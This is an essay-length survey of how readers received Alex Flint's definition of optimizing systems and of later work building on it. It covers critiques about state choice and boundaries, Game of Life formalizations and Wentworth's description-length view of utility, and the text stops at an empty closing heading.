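# The reception of Alex Flint's "The ground of optimization" and the work that builds on it

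## What Flint proposed and how readers ranked it

In mathematics and computer science, optimization means finding the input that makes some quantity as large or as small as possible, such as the shortest route between two towns. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that works on getting AI systems to do what people want, use the word more loosely. They may say that an AI system, a company or a species optimizes for something when it keeps pushing the world towards one kind of outcome. Many arguments about the dangers of advanced AI rely on this looser sense, but the definitions proposed before 2020 had counterexamples, including a bottle cap.

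In June 2020 Alex Flint proposed a new definition of optimization in *The ground of optimization*, an essay on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI. Flint wanted to know what a computer program solving an optimization problem has in common with a team of people building a house. Readers criticized parts of the definition, and Flint defended some of those parts. Other writers, especially John Wentworth, built on the idea.

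### The definition

Flint defines an optimizing system as a physical system that tends to move from any state in a large set into a much smaller set, even when something disturbs it on the way. The large set is the basin of attraction and the small one is the target configuration set. Both lie inside the configuration space, the set of all states the system could be in.

In the house example, Flint imagines a sealed chamber containing builders, food, lighting, materials and a blueprint. The basin of attraction contains every arrangement with living builders and usable materials, and the target set contains the arrangements in which a house matching the blueprint stands. If someone knocks down a wall at night, the builders rebuild it the next day. But scrambling the chamber's atoms thoroughly enough would leave no builders, and no house would appear.

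Flint's account deliberately leaves out the word "optimizer." The usual picture has an engine that does the optimizing and an object that undergoes it. This works well enough for a robot moving a vase but not for a tree, because Flint concludes that no part of a tree does the optimizing. Natural selection explains how the seed came to exist, but it isn't present in the patch of ground where the tree is growing. DNA is present there, but every cell carries its own copy, damage to a few copies changes little, and DNA does nothing without the cell around it.

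Daniel Filan, an alignment researcher, had raised a related puzzle: is the human liver an optimizer for its owner's bank balance, since a person without a liver earns no money? Flint rejects the question. In his view, the person and the surrounding economy together form an optimizing system, and asking which organ is doing the optimizing is like asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. This view builds on Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's work on embedded agency, which describes the problems that arise when a theory places an agent outside the world it acts on. Flint proposes studying the whole system from the start and accepting that "is X an optimizer?" will sometimes have no answer.

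In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky measured optimization after the fact, by how unlikely chance alone was to produce an outcome at least as good as the actual one, judged by the agent's own preferences. A one-in-a-million result counts as about 20 bits of optimization. Flint instead asks whether the system would still reach its target if something knocked it off course, a test that requires neither an agent nor preferences.

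Flint then gives three ways in which optimizing systems differ from one another.

Robustness is the number of dimensions along which one can disturb the system, and how far along each, without changing where it ends up. A ball rolling in a valley recovers from a shove, but a fence across the slope will stop it. A capable robot in the valley with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom can lift it over the fence. Flint therefore treats optimization as a matter of degree, with the ball alone near the weak end.

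Duality is the extent to which one can tell an engine apart from an object. It is high for the robot and its vase and low for the tree. Systems with high duality tend to have a particular weakness. The robot and vase system may withstand almost anything that happens to the vase but fail when a single bit flips in the robot's memory. Similarly, adding the robot to the valley makes the ball's progress more robust but also creates many new ways to disrupt it.

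Retargetability is the degree to which a microscopic change can give an optimizing system a different target without stopping it from optimizing. Flipping one sign in the robot's code may make it carry the ball to the highest point of the valley just as persistently. No tiny change can retarget a ball rolling on its own. The tree falls in between, because changing the shape of the leaves it grows would require editing the genetic code in all its cells at once.

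Flint talks about "quantifying" systems in these ways but gives no formula for any of them. Robustness in particular depends on how one counts dimensions, and the number of dimensions in a physical system depends on how many the person describing it chooses to list.

### The square root of two

The first worked example in *The ground of optimization* is a few lines of Python that find the square root of 2. The program minimises (x² − 2)², which reaches its lowest possible value, zero, when x² equals 2. It uses gradient descent: work out the slope at the current estimate, move a little way downhill, and repeat until the slope is almost flat. The slope at x is 4x(x² − 2) and the step size is 0.001, so the rule for each step is

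new x = x − 0.001 · 4x(x² − 2) = x · (1 − 0.004(x² − 2)).

Each step multiplies the estimate x by a factor slightly less than 1 if x is a little above √2, which shrinks it, and slightly more than 1 if x is positive and below √2, which increases it. From Flint's starting guess of 1.0, the program needs roughly 1,300 steps to settle.

Flint was struck that one can pause the program halfway, overwrite the estimate with another number, let it run on, and get the same answer down to the last bit. Very little software behaves like this. Overwriting a variable at random in a running web server will probably make it crash or return nonsense.

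Flint adds that the first guess can be "any number whatsoever", and takes the basin to include every number the computer can represent. The essay does not test this, and under the rule above it is false for some numbers. If someone overwrites the estimate with 10, the factor is 1 − 0.004 × 98 = 0.608. The next estimate is 6.08, the one after is 5.23, and the program gradually returns to √2. With 20, the factor is −0.592, so the next estimate is −11.84. The program then ends at −√2, which also makes (x² − 2)² zero, but Flint asked for √2.

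| Estimate overwritten with | Next estimate | The one after | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.08 | 5.23 | √2 |
| 20 | −11.84 | −5.30 | −√2 |
| 22 | −20.42 | 13.46 | √2 |
| 23 | −25.48 | 40.51 | nowhere: it diverges |
| −1 | −1.004 | −1.008 | −√2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | stops at 0 |

Any positive estimate below about 15.9 returns to √2. Between about 15.9 and 22.4, the program jumps across zero at least once, and the number of jumps determines which root it finds. Above about 22.4, the square root of 502, the factor drops below −1 and each jump is longer than the last. In fewer than ten steps from 23, the estimate becomes too large for the computer to store. If the program starts at zero, where the slope is flat, it stops immediately with the wrong answer.

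So the claim about the first guess is false, but the error doesn't undermine the definition. Elsewhere in the essay, Flint says that every basin has a finite extent and an outer edge, that a system pushed past that edge "dies", and that an existential catastrophe would be life on Earth going past its own edge. The square-root program's basin also has an edge, whose exact position can be calculated and depends on the step size. With a step size of 0.0001, the program can handle estimates up to about 70.7. A correct description of the system must either add −√2 to the target set or exclude from the basin the starting points that lead there, and the definition permits either.

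The example is also robust only to changes in the estimate, as Flint says. Setting the step size to 1 while leaving the estimate at 1.0 makes the next two estimates 5 and −455.

### Flint's verdicts

Most of the essay applies the definition to examples. A tree in a sealed plot of fertile ground is an optimizing system because it grows towards full size whether it starts as a seed, sapling or stump. Cutting off a branch changes the tree's final shape, but the target set includes every full-grown shape, so the tree still reaches the target set.

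Billiard balls rolling around a table are not an optimizing system, because moving one of them in mid-roll changes where they come to rest. A satellite in orbit is not one either, because a nudge puts it into a new orbit and nothing brings it back to the old one.

The bottle cap was another of Filan's puzzles. A cap keeps water in a bottle, and only a small fraction of the possible arrangements of the water molecules are inside the bottle, so some definitions count the cap as an optimizer. Flint answers that it isn't one, because the water starts inside and stays there, which makes the target set as large as the basin. A molecule placed outside has no tendency to go back in. Readers disputed the reasoning about both the cap and the satellite.

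Flint reaches nearly the same conclusion about the universe as a whole as about the bottle cap. The universe drifts towards maximum disorder, but almost all of its possible states are already close to maximum disorder, so the target set fills nearly the whole basin. Flint calls it, at best, an extremely weak optimizing system.

### Reception

Ben Pace, of the team that runs LessWrong, curated Flint's essay, which means the site's staff chose it for wider attention. Four days after the essay appeared, Rohin Shah made it one of two highlights in issue 105 of the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of alignment research.

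Shah judged the definition "significantly better than any previous attempt to ground optimization". Shah had argued earlier that a definition of optimization or goal-directed behaviour should account for generalization, meaning whether a system still succeeds when circumstances change, and saw Flint's emphasis on disturbances as a way to do this. Shah also liked that the definition draws no fixed line between agent and environment, and in a separate comment redefined several other alignment terms using it.

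The Alignment Newsletter's one reservation was that the definition relies on counterfactuals. Whether something is an optimizing system depends on what it would do after disturbances that may never happen, and watching it run undisturbed can't show that. Shah's summary also goes slightly beyond the original by measuring an optimizing system's power by its robustness and by how small its target set is. Flint requires a small target set but does not include its size among his three measures. Shah's addition restores part of Yudkowsky's concern with improbable outcomes.

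LessWrong's annual review, in which members look back at an earlier year's posts, was a slower and broader test. The review of 2020's posts took about two months and ended in February 2022. Members nominated posts, and a nominated post needed at least one written review to reach the final vote. Members could then vote for or against a post, based on whether they thought it had made a significant intellectual contribution. According to *Voting Results for the 2020 Review*, members nominated 400 posts, 121 reached the final vote, and 211 people cast 2,877 votes.

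The organisers tallied those votes for everybody and also separately for members with at least 1,000 karma, the score that members build up when others upvote their writing. The full electorate ranked a calculator of Covid risk first, while the high-karma members chose a draft report on when transformative AI might arrive. One of the organisers noted under *Voting Results for the 2020 Review* that Flint's essay came either 10th or 11th, depending on the tally, trading places with a post called *Simulacra Levels and their Interactions*. LessWrong's source code now includes the essay in a list of review winners, *reviewWinnerCategories.ts*, under "ai" rather than "optimization", a category that includes posts on voting theory and the Amish.

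Tenth or eleventh out of 400 is a strong result, and it came some eighteen months after publication, when the novelty had worn off. It is good evidence that people on this forum remembered the essay and thought it important, but weak evidence that the definition is correct. The voters were volunteers from a single community, and on average each voted on only 13 or 14 of the 121 posts. They were also judging contribution, so someone who thought Flint was wrong about satellites could still vote for the essay. The mistaken remark about the first guess was not corrected during the process and is still in the text.

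Links give a little more evidence of use. More than eighty posts and comments link to *The ground of optimization*, the earliest from the weekend it appeared and the latest from May 2026. They include several of Wentworth's main essays and the Long-Term Future Fund's report on its July 2021 grants. Some only mention it in passing, and a post may link to it to criticize it rather than build on it.

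Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, wrote the only formal review of Flint's essay. Kosoy found the definition useful but not especially novel, and objected that it leaves out learning. According to *2020 Review*, the organisers paid Kosoy $200 for the review, twice what they paid each of the other reviewers in the same batch. Posts needed a review to reach the final vote, and Kosoy's review met that requirement for Flint's essay.

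## Objections about the choice of states, boundary and time

Flint wrote that people discover optimizing systems rather than design them, which suggests that whether a tree or a satellite is one doesn't depend on the observer. Several readers doubted this. To apply the definition, someone has to list the possible states, choose the basin and the target, set the system's boundary and decide which influences count as disturbances. A different choice can change whether something counts as an optimizing system, even if its physical behavior is the same.

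### Padding the list of states

Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher, called the definition his favourite so far, but showed that a change in how a system is described can enlarge its basin without enlarging its target. Dummy variables can be added to the description of any system, with the stipulation that they all reset to zero after each step. Each added variable makes the basin larger, and the target stays the same size.

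Suppose a system has eight possible starting states, all of which lead to one target state. Going from eight states to one takes three halvings, or 3 bits of optimization. If the description of the same system also includes ten on/off switches that always reset to off, each starting state comes in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions. There are then 8,192 starting states and still only one target, so the score rises to 13 bits although nothing of interest has changed. Robustness rises too, because there are ten more dimensions along which to disturb the system.

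In the comments, Flint proposed measuring the degree of optimization by the size of the target set relative to the basin. Gleave's switches can change that ratio by an arbitrarily large factor.

Gleave suggested a repair: use Occam's razor and prefer the simplest configuration space. That would get rid of the switches, but he suspected that observers with different ideas of simplicity would still get different answers. He wanted a guarantee like the one for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given piece of data. This length depends on the programming language. But a program written in language A will run in language B if one attaches a translator, and the translator's length doesn't depend on the data. So there is a constant c such that

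|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c for every x,

where K_A(x) is the length of the shortest program for x in language A. No such constant exists for bits of optimization if observers may add switches freely, since one more switch always adds one more bit. Gleave thought a guarantee might be impossible even for observers who follow Occam's razor.

He also gave an example without artificial padding. A program that repeatedly sets a variable to 0 scores 8 bits if the variable is 8 bits long and 64 bits if it is 64 bits long, yet the task is no harder. Occam's razor doesn't help much here, because the extra bits really are in the computer's memory. Gleave wondered whether the measure should account for how many other optimizing systems share the same target, since many programs set a variable to zero but very few arrangements of matter build a particular house. Flint does not seem to have answered him.

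"Smaller" is hard to define when there are infinitely many states. The LessWrong user DragonGod, in *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space*, considered a program that calculates square roots. It may start from any positive number and end in a narrow interval around the root, but in the set-theoretic sense that interval has as many members as the set of all positive numbers.

Comparing lengths instead gives a result that depends on how one writes the numbers down. In Flint's square-root program, all positive estimates below about 15.9 lead to √2. If any answer between 1.41 and 1.42 counts as success, the target is 1/1,590 of the basin's length, or 10.6 bits. If one records each estimate x as x/(1 + x), which loses no information, the same target is 1/549 of the basin's length, or 9.1 bits.

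### Redrawing the basin and the boundary

A researcher at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory wrote a longer critique, which a colleague posted under the username alenglander. She noticed that Flint words his definition in three slightly different ways and gives no criteria for the size of the basin or the target. She then reexamined his examples of things that are not optimizing systems.

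Flint had dismissed the bottle cap as an example of optimization partly because its basin is no larger than its target. The researcher imagined a bottle in a sealed room with a cap that lets water molecules in but not out, so that every molecule eventually hits the cap and gets trapped. This is an optimizing system if the basin is the whole room but not if it is the inside of the bottle, even though the cap is the same in both cases. She suggested first requiring a basin larger than the target, then judging by the system's behaviour whether it is optimizing.

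No passive material could do what her cap does, because it would have to concentrate water vapour without using energy. A powered device could concentrate the vapour, and Flint would probably accept it as an optimizing system. He told another commenter that a container built to evaporate water and condense it in the middle would count, rather like a ball rolling downhill. His verdict on an ordinary cap also holds for the larger basin, because molecules outside still have no tendency to go in. But the researcher was right that he can't rule out the cap by pointing to a basin he chose himself.

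The researcher's satellite example is a stronger objection. Flint took the target to be the satellite's present orbit, but she took it to be "a scorched pile of junk on the surface of the Earth". Atmospheric drag brings satellites down, at least from low orbits, and a nudge won't prevent this unless it sends the satellite away from Earth altogether. With that target, the satellite resembles the ball in the valley. Many satellites also carry thrusters that hold them in a chosen orbit. If the thrusters are part of the system, it is an optimizing system for that orbit and drag is a disturbance, but for the junk target these roles are reversed.

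Flint is not consistent about satellites either. He first says that a satellite in orbit is not an optimizing system. Near the end of *The ground of optimization*, however, he gives one as an example of a limit cycle, a loop of states that a system settles into, and he places every state of such a loop in the target set. That would make the satellite an optimizing system. His original verdict is better for a satellite without thrusters, because a system that settles into a loop should return to it after a nudge, and such a satellite would not.

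The billiard balls are her weakest example. She argued that on a frictionless table with perfectly elastic collisions, the balls would keep bouncing until each fell into a pocket, so the table tends towards having all its balls in pockets and friction is a disturbance. She conceded that some balls might get stuck in a repeating pattern, and proposed a robot to nudge them. But Flint requires the tendency to continue despite disturbances, and on a real table friction usually stops the balls before they reach the pockets. It is hard to distinguish what she called an optimizing system "that never actually optimizes" from a system that simply isn't an optimizing system.

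Daniel Filan's example of the liver also raises the boundary problem. Flint took Filan to be asking whether the liver is an optimizer. Filan replied that it clearly is, since it performs its tasks reliably and helps keep the body's chemistry stable, and that he had meant to deny only that it optimizes its owner's income. Flint's definition can fit both claims. The liver and its blood supply form a system that recovers from disturbances to blood chemistry, whereas optimizing income requires Flint's larger system of person and economy. So the question of whether the liver is an optimizer has an answer once someone specifies a target and a boundary, which is more than Flint had allowed.

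### The mushroom

The user clwainwright argued that no closed physical system satisfies the definition, although Flint describes optimizing systems as physically closed. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of atoms are compatible with a system's overall condition, and it tends to rise in a closed system. Such a system therefore can't move from many arrangements into few, as the definition requires.

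A defender could say that a growing tree isn't a closed system, because sunlight comes in and heat goes out. Clwainwright therefore proposed a sealed box of dirt, air and fungal spores in which a mushroom grows. If the tree is an optimizing system, then surely the mushroom is too. But the atoms in the box can form a full-grown mushroom and its surroundings in vastly more ways than they could form the original dirt and nutrients, so the target is larger than the basin if each arrangement of atoms is counted separately.

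Flint had considered a related problem, that every system eventually runs down, and offered two possible refinements: assume an outside power source, or require the tendency to last only until some time T. Neither helps with the mushroom, because it lives on what is already in the box and grows long before the box runs down.

The obvious solution is to count coarser states, such as "mushroom" and "no mushroom", and ignore the positions of individual atoms. Clwainwright saw no rigorous way to choose these states. They might also make an optimizer of another commenter's example, a metal bar that is hot at one end, because its temperature evens out from almost any starting condition.

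Suppose the two halves of the bar share 100 units of heat, each of which can be in either half. There are 101 possible divisions, from 0 and 100 to 100 and 0. In 21 of these, the heat is split fairly evenly, with 40 to 60 units on the left, so moving into that range counts as about 2.3 bits of optimization. But those 21 divisions contain about 96% of all the ways to place the individual units, so if we count placements instead, the same change amounts to about 0.05 bits. Counting placements therefore gives the bar almost no credit for evening out and excludes the mushroom, while counting divisions includes both as optimization.

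Flint does not seem to have answered clwainwright. *Defining optimization*, a page on the wiki of the research group Dovetail, accepts that simple systems with attractors are optimizers, though boring ones. The group still considers the definition of an optimizing system an open problem.

### Solvers that run only once

John Wentworth's main objection was that the definition requires time. A system has to begin outside the target set and end inside it, but some programs solve optimization problems without starting from a guess and improving it. For instance, a program can minimise x² − 6x + 10 by setting the slope, 2x − 6, to zero and solving for x = 3. Wentworth asked why such a program should not count as an optimizer. He added that a minimisation problem does not involve time, so it would be surprising if time were essential to solving one.

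Flint conceded that people ordinarily call one-pass methods optimization and that his definition departs from this usage. He defended it anyway because these methods lack the property that had struck him in the square-root program, which corrects errors introduced while it runs. His example was Gaussian elimination, which solves simultaneous equations by subtracting multiples of one equation from another. Given x + y = 5 and x − y = 1, subtracting leaves 2y = 4, so y = 2 and x = 3. If a memory error flips one bit and turns the 4 into a 6, the program reports y = 3 and x = 2. An iterative method would instead reduce the error over its remaining steps.

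The recovery isn't quite as exact as Flint's essay claimed. When a commenter asked whether the last digit always comes out the same, Flint admitted that most numerical algorithms are less stable than that. His program stops once the slope is below 10⁻⁸, so its answers differ by about a billionth depending on whether it approaches √2 from above or below.

Flint also pointed out that many apparently direct methods contain an iterative step, such as computing the square root in the quadratic formula. Wentworth answered that this step solves only the subproblem of finding a good square root and has no bearing on the purpose of the larger calculation. He thought much reasoning works like this, with iterative optimizers solving subproblems within a larger procedure that isn't iterative. If an AI system worked that way, aligning its iterative optimizers might not align the system as a whole.

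In a later discussion, someone asked Wentworth why the starting point couldn't be the initial state of the computer. The run of a one-pass solver is a path through the possible states of the machine's memory. The register for the answer could hold anything at the beginning and holds 3 at the end, so the range of possible states narrows. But by this standard, any program that overwrites a register would also count as optimizing. For example, the instruction "set x to 0" takes a 64-bit register from 2⁶⁴ possible values to one.

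Flint requires a system to recover from interference, which excludes that instruction if it runs only once, since a value that someone changes afterwards stays changed. It doesn't exclude Gleave's program, which sets the variable to 0 over and over and so corrects any interference with it. Gaussian elimination would also qualify if it ran in a loop and began each time from a protected copy of the equations. Flint's test therefore picks out a real property, repeated correction, but that property is neither necessary nor sufficient for solving a difficult problem.

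### Optimizing systems in the Game of Life

Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar tried to make the definition precise in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (October 2021). Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. A live cell survives each step if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. All other cells die or stay dead. The states and rules are fixed, so nobody can add a variable to them.

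Krakovna and Kumar matched some of Flint's examples with patterns in the game:

| Flint's example | Pattern in Life | Behaviour | Optimizing system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | Block | A two-by-two square that stays as it is | No |
| Satellite | Glider | Travels across the board and doesn't resume its path after a deflection | No |
| Ball in a valley | Eater | Absorbs certain gliders and regains its shape | Yes |
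| Ball in a valley with a robot | Mobile eater (hypothetical) | Goes looking for patterns to absorb | Yes |

Krakovna and Kumar's definition puts a pattern p, such as an eater, into a context c, which is the rest of the board. A "mask" marks the cells that belong to p. The pattern is robust for a target set P within a set of contexts C if, for every context in C, the game reaches a board in P. The basin of attraction is the largest set of contexts for which this holds. Disturbances are part of the starting board, so a glider that will hit the eater after fifty steps is already on its way at step zero. Krakovna and Kumar acknowledged that some interventions from outside the game probably can't be represented this way.

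They treated retargetability similarly. A pattern is retargetable for a set of goals if, for each goal, a small change makes it robust for that goal. Rotating a glider gun, which fires a stream of gliders, can aim it at any quarter of the board, and changing the input to a computer built from Life cells changes its output. They suspected that retargetability conflicts with robustness because the surroundings can also make the small change, as when a stray glider alters the computer's input and so gives it a new target.

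The mask addresses part of the Applied Physics Laboratory critique. Someone must still choose the mask, but two people who disagree about a verdict can now see whether they drew the boundary in different places. The mask does not address Wentworth's objection, because the definition still describes a process that runs in steps.

Gleave's objection can also be made with the game's own cells in place of switches. Suppose each of ten well-separated spots on the empty part of the board either is empty or holds one live cell. A lone cell has no neighbours, so it dies at the next step. All 1,024 possible starting boards therefore become the same board, and whatever pattern is in the middle appears to have gained 10 bits. Krakovna and Kumar originally listed the empty board as an optimizing system because stray cells die out on it, but they withdrew the example when they realized that the same reasoning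 would admit every finite pattern.

One commenter proposed treating a distant cell and an eater as two independent systems, because the cell dies before either can affect the other. The same approach would treat Gleave's switches as separate from the system he attached them to.

Krakovna and Kumar also left the size of a set undefined. They considered counting the boards in it, counting live cells, and using Kolmogorov complexity, and found none of these clearly correct. Some of their verdicts depend on which measure is used. A block that loses any one of its four cells regrows it at the next step, so it has a basin of at least five states and a target of one. (The commenter with the metal bar pointed out that the bottle cap similarly springs back when bent.) But a live cell placed next to a block can destroy it. The "no" for the block in the table is a judgement that it survives too few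 disturbances.

clwainwright's objection does not apply to the Game of Life, but only because the game's rules destroy information. Two different boards can turn into the same board, so the earlier board can't always be recovered from the later one. In *Consider using reversible automata for alignment research* (December 2022), Alex Altair argued that the laws of physics appear to be reversible and recommended studying grid worlds with reversible rules. In a finite reversible world, every run eventually returns to its starting state. Altair concluded that long-term optimization is impossible there, because the system visits all the states it can reach equally often.

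Adding a time limit doesn't fix the definition if one counts complete states. A reversible rule never merges two states, so eight starting states are still eight different states after any number of steps. A ball released from eight places in a valley stops at the bottom each time, but friction leaves the molecules of the valley in eight different arrangements. The possibilities narrow to one only if one tracks the ball and ignores the molecules. Flint's essay allows this when it first describes optimization as a process in which "some part of the universe" moves towards a target, but it gives no rule for choosing the part.

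## Ranking states, and John Wentworth's work

Some readers objected to the target set. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued that a system can "evolve towards" a set of states only if there is already some measure of how close each state is to the set. He also pointed out that the goal of travelling ever faster has no target states, because a higher speed would always be better. A utility function, which gives every state a number, can easily represent this goal.

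Flint replied that every system fits some ranking of states, so a definition based on rankings would count every system as an optimizing system. The LessWrong user ESRogs answered that target sets have the same problem.

Flint's billiard table example supports ESRogs. Flint ruled the table out because a nudge changes where the balls come to rest. But if one ranks the table's states by how slowly the balls are moving, friction moves the table up the ranking from any starting state, and a nudge only delays it. A target set also works. If the target is the set of states in which every ball is at rest, the table meets Flint's definition, because those states are a tiny fraction of all possible arrangements and motions of the balls, and the table reaches one of them even after a nudge.

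The two approaches are also closer than the argument suggests. A target set is a utility function with only two values, 1 inside the set and 0 outside. A ranking is a series of target sets, each inside the last: faster than 10 km/h, faster than 20, and so on. Ngo's traveller keeps entering smaller sets and never reaches a final one.

Joe Collman's example, an AI that only keeps a chess set undisturbed, is hard to describe either as narrowing the possibilities or as moving up a ranking of states. Suppose the board holds a single king, and the AI puts it back whenever someone moves it. The king can start on any of 64 squares and can end on any of 64, so the possibilities don't narrow. No ranking of the squares captures the goal either, because the right square depends on where the king began. The difficulty disappears if the state includes the AI's memory. There are then 64 × 64 = 4,096 combinations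 of remembered square and actual square, and the AI returns the system to one of the 64 in which they match, which counts as 6 bits of optimization.

### Utility as description length

John Wentworth reinterprets utility functions in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021). Wentworth credits Yudkowsky and Flint with formalizing optimization as compression, and reuses Flint's house as the main example.

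The idea comes from information theory. A good code gives short records to common things, as Morse code does with a single dot for "e". If a model gives a state probability P, the best code for that model records the state in −log₂ P bits, so a state with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with probability 1/8 takes 3. People normally choose a model that matches the world, to keep the records short. Wentworth instead fixes a model in which there is probably a house, and treats building the house as changing the world until its record under that model is short.

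Any utility function u over a finite set of states can be turned into such a model. Give each state x the probability

P(x) = 2^u(x) / Z,

where Z is the sum of 2^u over all the states, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The description length of x is then

−log₂ P(x) = log₂ Z − u(x).

Since log₂ Z is the same for every state, taking averages gives

expected description length = log₂ Z − expected utility.

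Each extra unit of expected utility therefore removes one bit from the expected description, and whatever maximizes the first minimizes the second.

If four states have utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3, the values of 2^u are 1, 2, 4 and 8. These add up to 15, and log₂ 15 is about 3.91. Subtracting each utility from this gives description lengths of about 3.91, 2.91, 1.91 and 0.91 bits.

Wentworth splits the expected length into entropy, which measures how unpredictable the final state is, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the actual probabilities are from the model's.

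| Where the system ends up | Expected utility | Entropy | Divergence | Expected length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any state, equally likely | 1.5 | 2.00 | 0.41 | 2.41 |
| Each state as often as the model predicts | 2.27 | 1.64 | 0 | 1.64 |
| Always the best state | 3 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Always the worst state | 0 | 0 | 3.91 | 3.91 |

The last two rows are equally predictable and differ only in their divergence. Wentworth interprets optimization as making the world look like the model, but the second row matches the model exactly and still does worse than the third. One commenter pointed out that an optimizer that can bring about any distribution will make the best state certain.

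Wentworth's interpretation works when the entropy can't change, which he thought thermodynamics might ensure. *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* also gives a way to hold the entropy fixed in the model. If someone can set a variable by flipping a coin or rolling a die, the model can assume that both always happen and both results are recorded, and that the person chooses only which result to copy into the variable. The total entropy is then the same whichever they choose.

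The number of bits saved depends partly on convention. Doubling every utility leaves an agent's choices unchanged, but it changes the four lengths to 6.41, 4.41, 2.41 and 0.41 bits. Going from an even spread to the best state then saves 3 bits instead of 1.5. Wentworth noted that utilities can be rescaled but didn't point out the effect on the bits saved when a commenter, localdeity, questioned the measure.

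localdeity imagined someone who likes three quarters of all possible states and hates the rest. Satisfying that person narrows the possibilities by only 0.42 bits, however much the difference matters to them. Wentworth called this a feature, since utilities have no absolute size and compression does give a sense in which a change is large or small. That is true if one counts how far the possible states narrow, but the saving in description length depends on the scale chosen for the utilities.

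localdeity also pointed out that narrowing the possibilities is a poor guide to effort. Ten heavy rocks can go into a wall of 100 cubby-holes in about 2⁴⁴ ways, so filling exactly the top row and filling exactly the bottom row each take about 44 bits, but the top row takes more lifting. Wentworth answered that energy spent on lifting could have improved something elsewhere, so the calculation should include the rest of the world. localdeity was not persuaded: a robot might use the same energy to turn one huge die or a thousand small ones, and the small dice would count for a thousand times as many bits.

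Goals with no upper limit cause problems here too. Daniel Kokotajlo asked how a utility function that can rise forever could match a description length that can't fall below zero. For Ngo's traveller, the sum Z would be infinite and every state would need infinitely many bits. Wentworth solves this by comparing how many more or fewer bits each state needs than some reference state. These differences stay finite, so the theory can handle Ngo's example, but it no longer gives actual code lengths.

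### What the theory leaves out

Wentworth's formal condition requires the optimizer to set a parameter so that the expected description is shorter than under the old setting, unless the old setting was already the best available. The condition has no basin of attraction, and it doesn't require the system to recover if someone disturbs the world afterwards. Wentworth does add that the optimizer's step should work from many initial settings, and compares this to Flint's perturbations, but the formula doesn't include this requirement.

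In return, a single step is enough to count as optimization, so the one-pass solvers that Wentworth had raised as an objection to Flint now qualify as optimizers. The theory also does not need a separate engine, because the parameter can change over time under the system's own dynamics, much as Flint's tree grows.

A more serious problem is that someone can choose the code after seeing what happened. If a rock lies in a field, they can write a code that gives "rock lying in a field" a very short description, and the rock then counts as minimizing description length. Flint's reply to Ngo applies equally here.

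Two commenters showed how much depends on the choice of code. Sonata Green wanted a wall with as many cubby-holes as possible. More holes can be arranged in more ways, so they seem to need longer descriptions. Wentworth recommended a code that gives smooth walls even longer descriptions. The user tailcalled described an engineer who speeds up a server. The server then runs a wider range of useful tasks, so it looks less compressible. Wentworth replied that the program's running time was what should be compressed.

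By January 2025 Wentworth had a better answer. He accepted that anything can be modelled as optimized for something, and asked whether modelling it that way gives a shorter description overall. Suppose the pieces in a pile of driftwood fit together into a neat sphere. Saying so describes a lot about every piece in a few words, whereas stating the "goal" of an ordinary rock takes about as long as describing the rock. This answers the objection well, but it brings back Gleave's worry about observers who measure simplicity differently. Wentworth's own example is a book of random numbers, which hardly compresses unless one already has another copy. He left open which background knowledge to assume.

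Wentworth guessed that the neuroscientist Karl Friston had probably already described all of the mathematics. A commenter, mattmacdermott, later matched Wentworth's formula to one term in Friston's account of how agents choose what to do.

### Optimization at a distance

The boundary between a system and its surroundings was the subject of Wentworth's *Optimization at a Distance* (2022), which links to Flint's essay but doesn't discuss it. The usual model of an agent draws a Cartesian boundary, a line across which observations enter and actions leave. Wentworth saw three problems with it:

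- Molecules in a person's hair constantly bump into air molecules. These interactions cross the boundary, but nobody would call them actions or observations.
- A driver often identifies with the car and not just with their own body, so the boundary seems to move.
- One can draw a boundary around a rock and declare that the rock "wants" to do whatever it does.

His solution is to count only the optimization of things far away, meaning things separated from the optimizer by many layers of cause and effect. The distance can be in time, as when someone plans a party weeks before it happens. This excludes the rock, because calling its own behaviour its goal doesn't show that it steers anything distant.

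To deal with the other two problems, Wentworth uses his own result, *The Telephone Theorem*, named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. Information about the original message can't increase from one player to the next, and it can't fall below zero, so it must eventually level off. From then on, each step must preserve almost all of the remaining information. In a box of gas, collisions soon scramble the positions of individual molecules, but the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume stay the same. Distant things therefore affect each other only through a summary of the information that is preserved between them. One reviewer found the mathematics close to tautological and saw no general way to find these summaries.

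Wentworth redefines actions and observations as the contents of this summary. The jostling of hair molecules mostly disappears from it, except for its effect on things like temperature. The boundary can also move without changing much. Whether one draws it at the driver's skin or at the car's bodywork, the same car reaches a distant junction at the same time. This partly answers the objection that Flint's verdicts depend on where one draws the boundary, because many boundaries now give the same result.

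Adam Shimi had earlier suggested to Wentworth that distance might matter. Wentworth had objected that one can convert any distant goal into a nearby one by scoring each action on its expected distant results. He now answered his own objection by saying that the conversion needn't work in reverse, so a system that optimizes its own actions may not be optimizing anything far away. But he admitted he hadn't shown that some systems optimize at a distance and others don't, so the definition might still include everything.

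The commenter aysja described a person who presses buttons according to the internal state of a rock. The rock then affects distant things, but it seems wrong to draw the boundary around the rock, the person or both. Wentworth replied that *Optimization at a Distance* wasn't meant to settle which boundary is right, and that it left out a necessary condition, that the optimization be robust to changes in the environment. He said the rock doesn't look like an optimizer because of this condition. Such robustness is Flint's main requirement, so the essay supplements his definition but can't replace it.

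aysja also mentioned bacteria, which seem like agents although the chemicals they follow are right next to them. Wentworth answered that a bacterium is optimizing its own future state, which is distant in time.

Shimi, commenting on the finished essay, thought it assumed away the difficult part, which is telling a clumsy, chimp-like creature from a dangerous agent when one has little data and no understanding of how either works. This is much harder than telling a rock from a person, because incompetence can make a goal hard to detect. Wentworth did not reply to this in the comments.

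### Losing bits on the way

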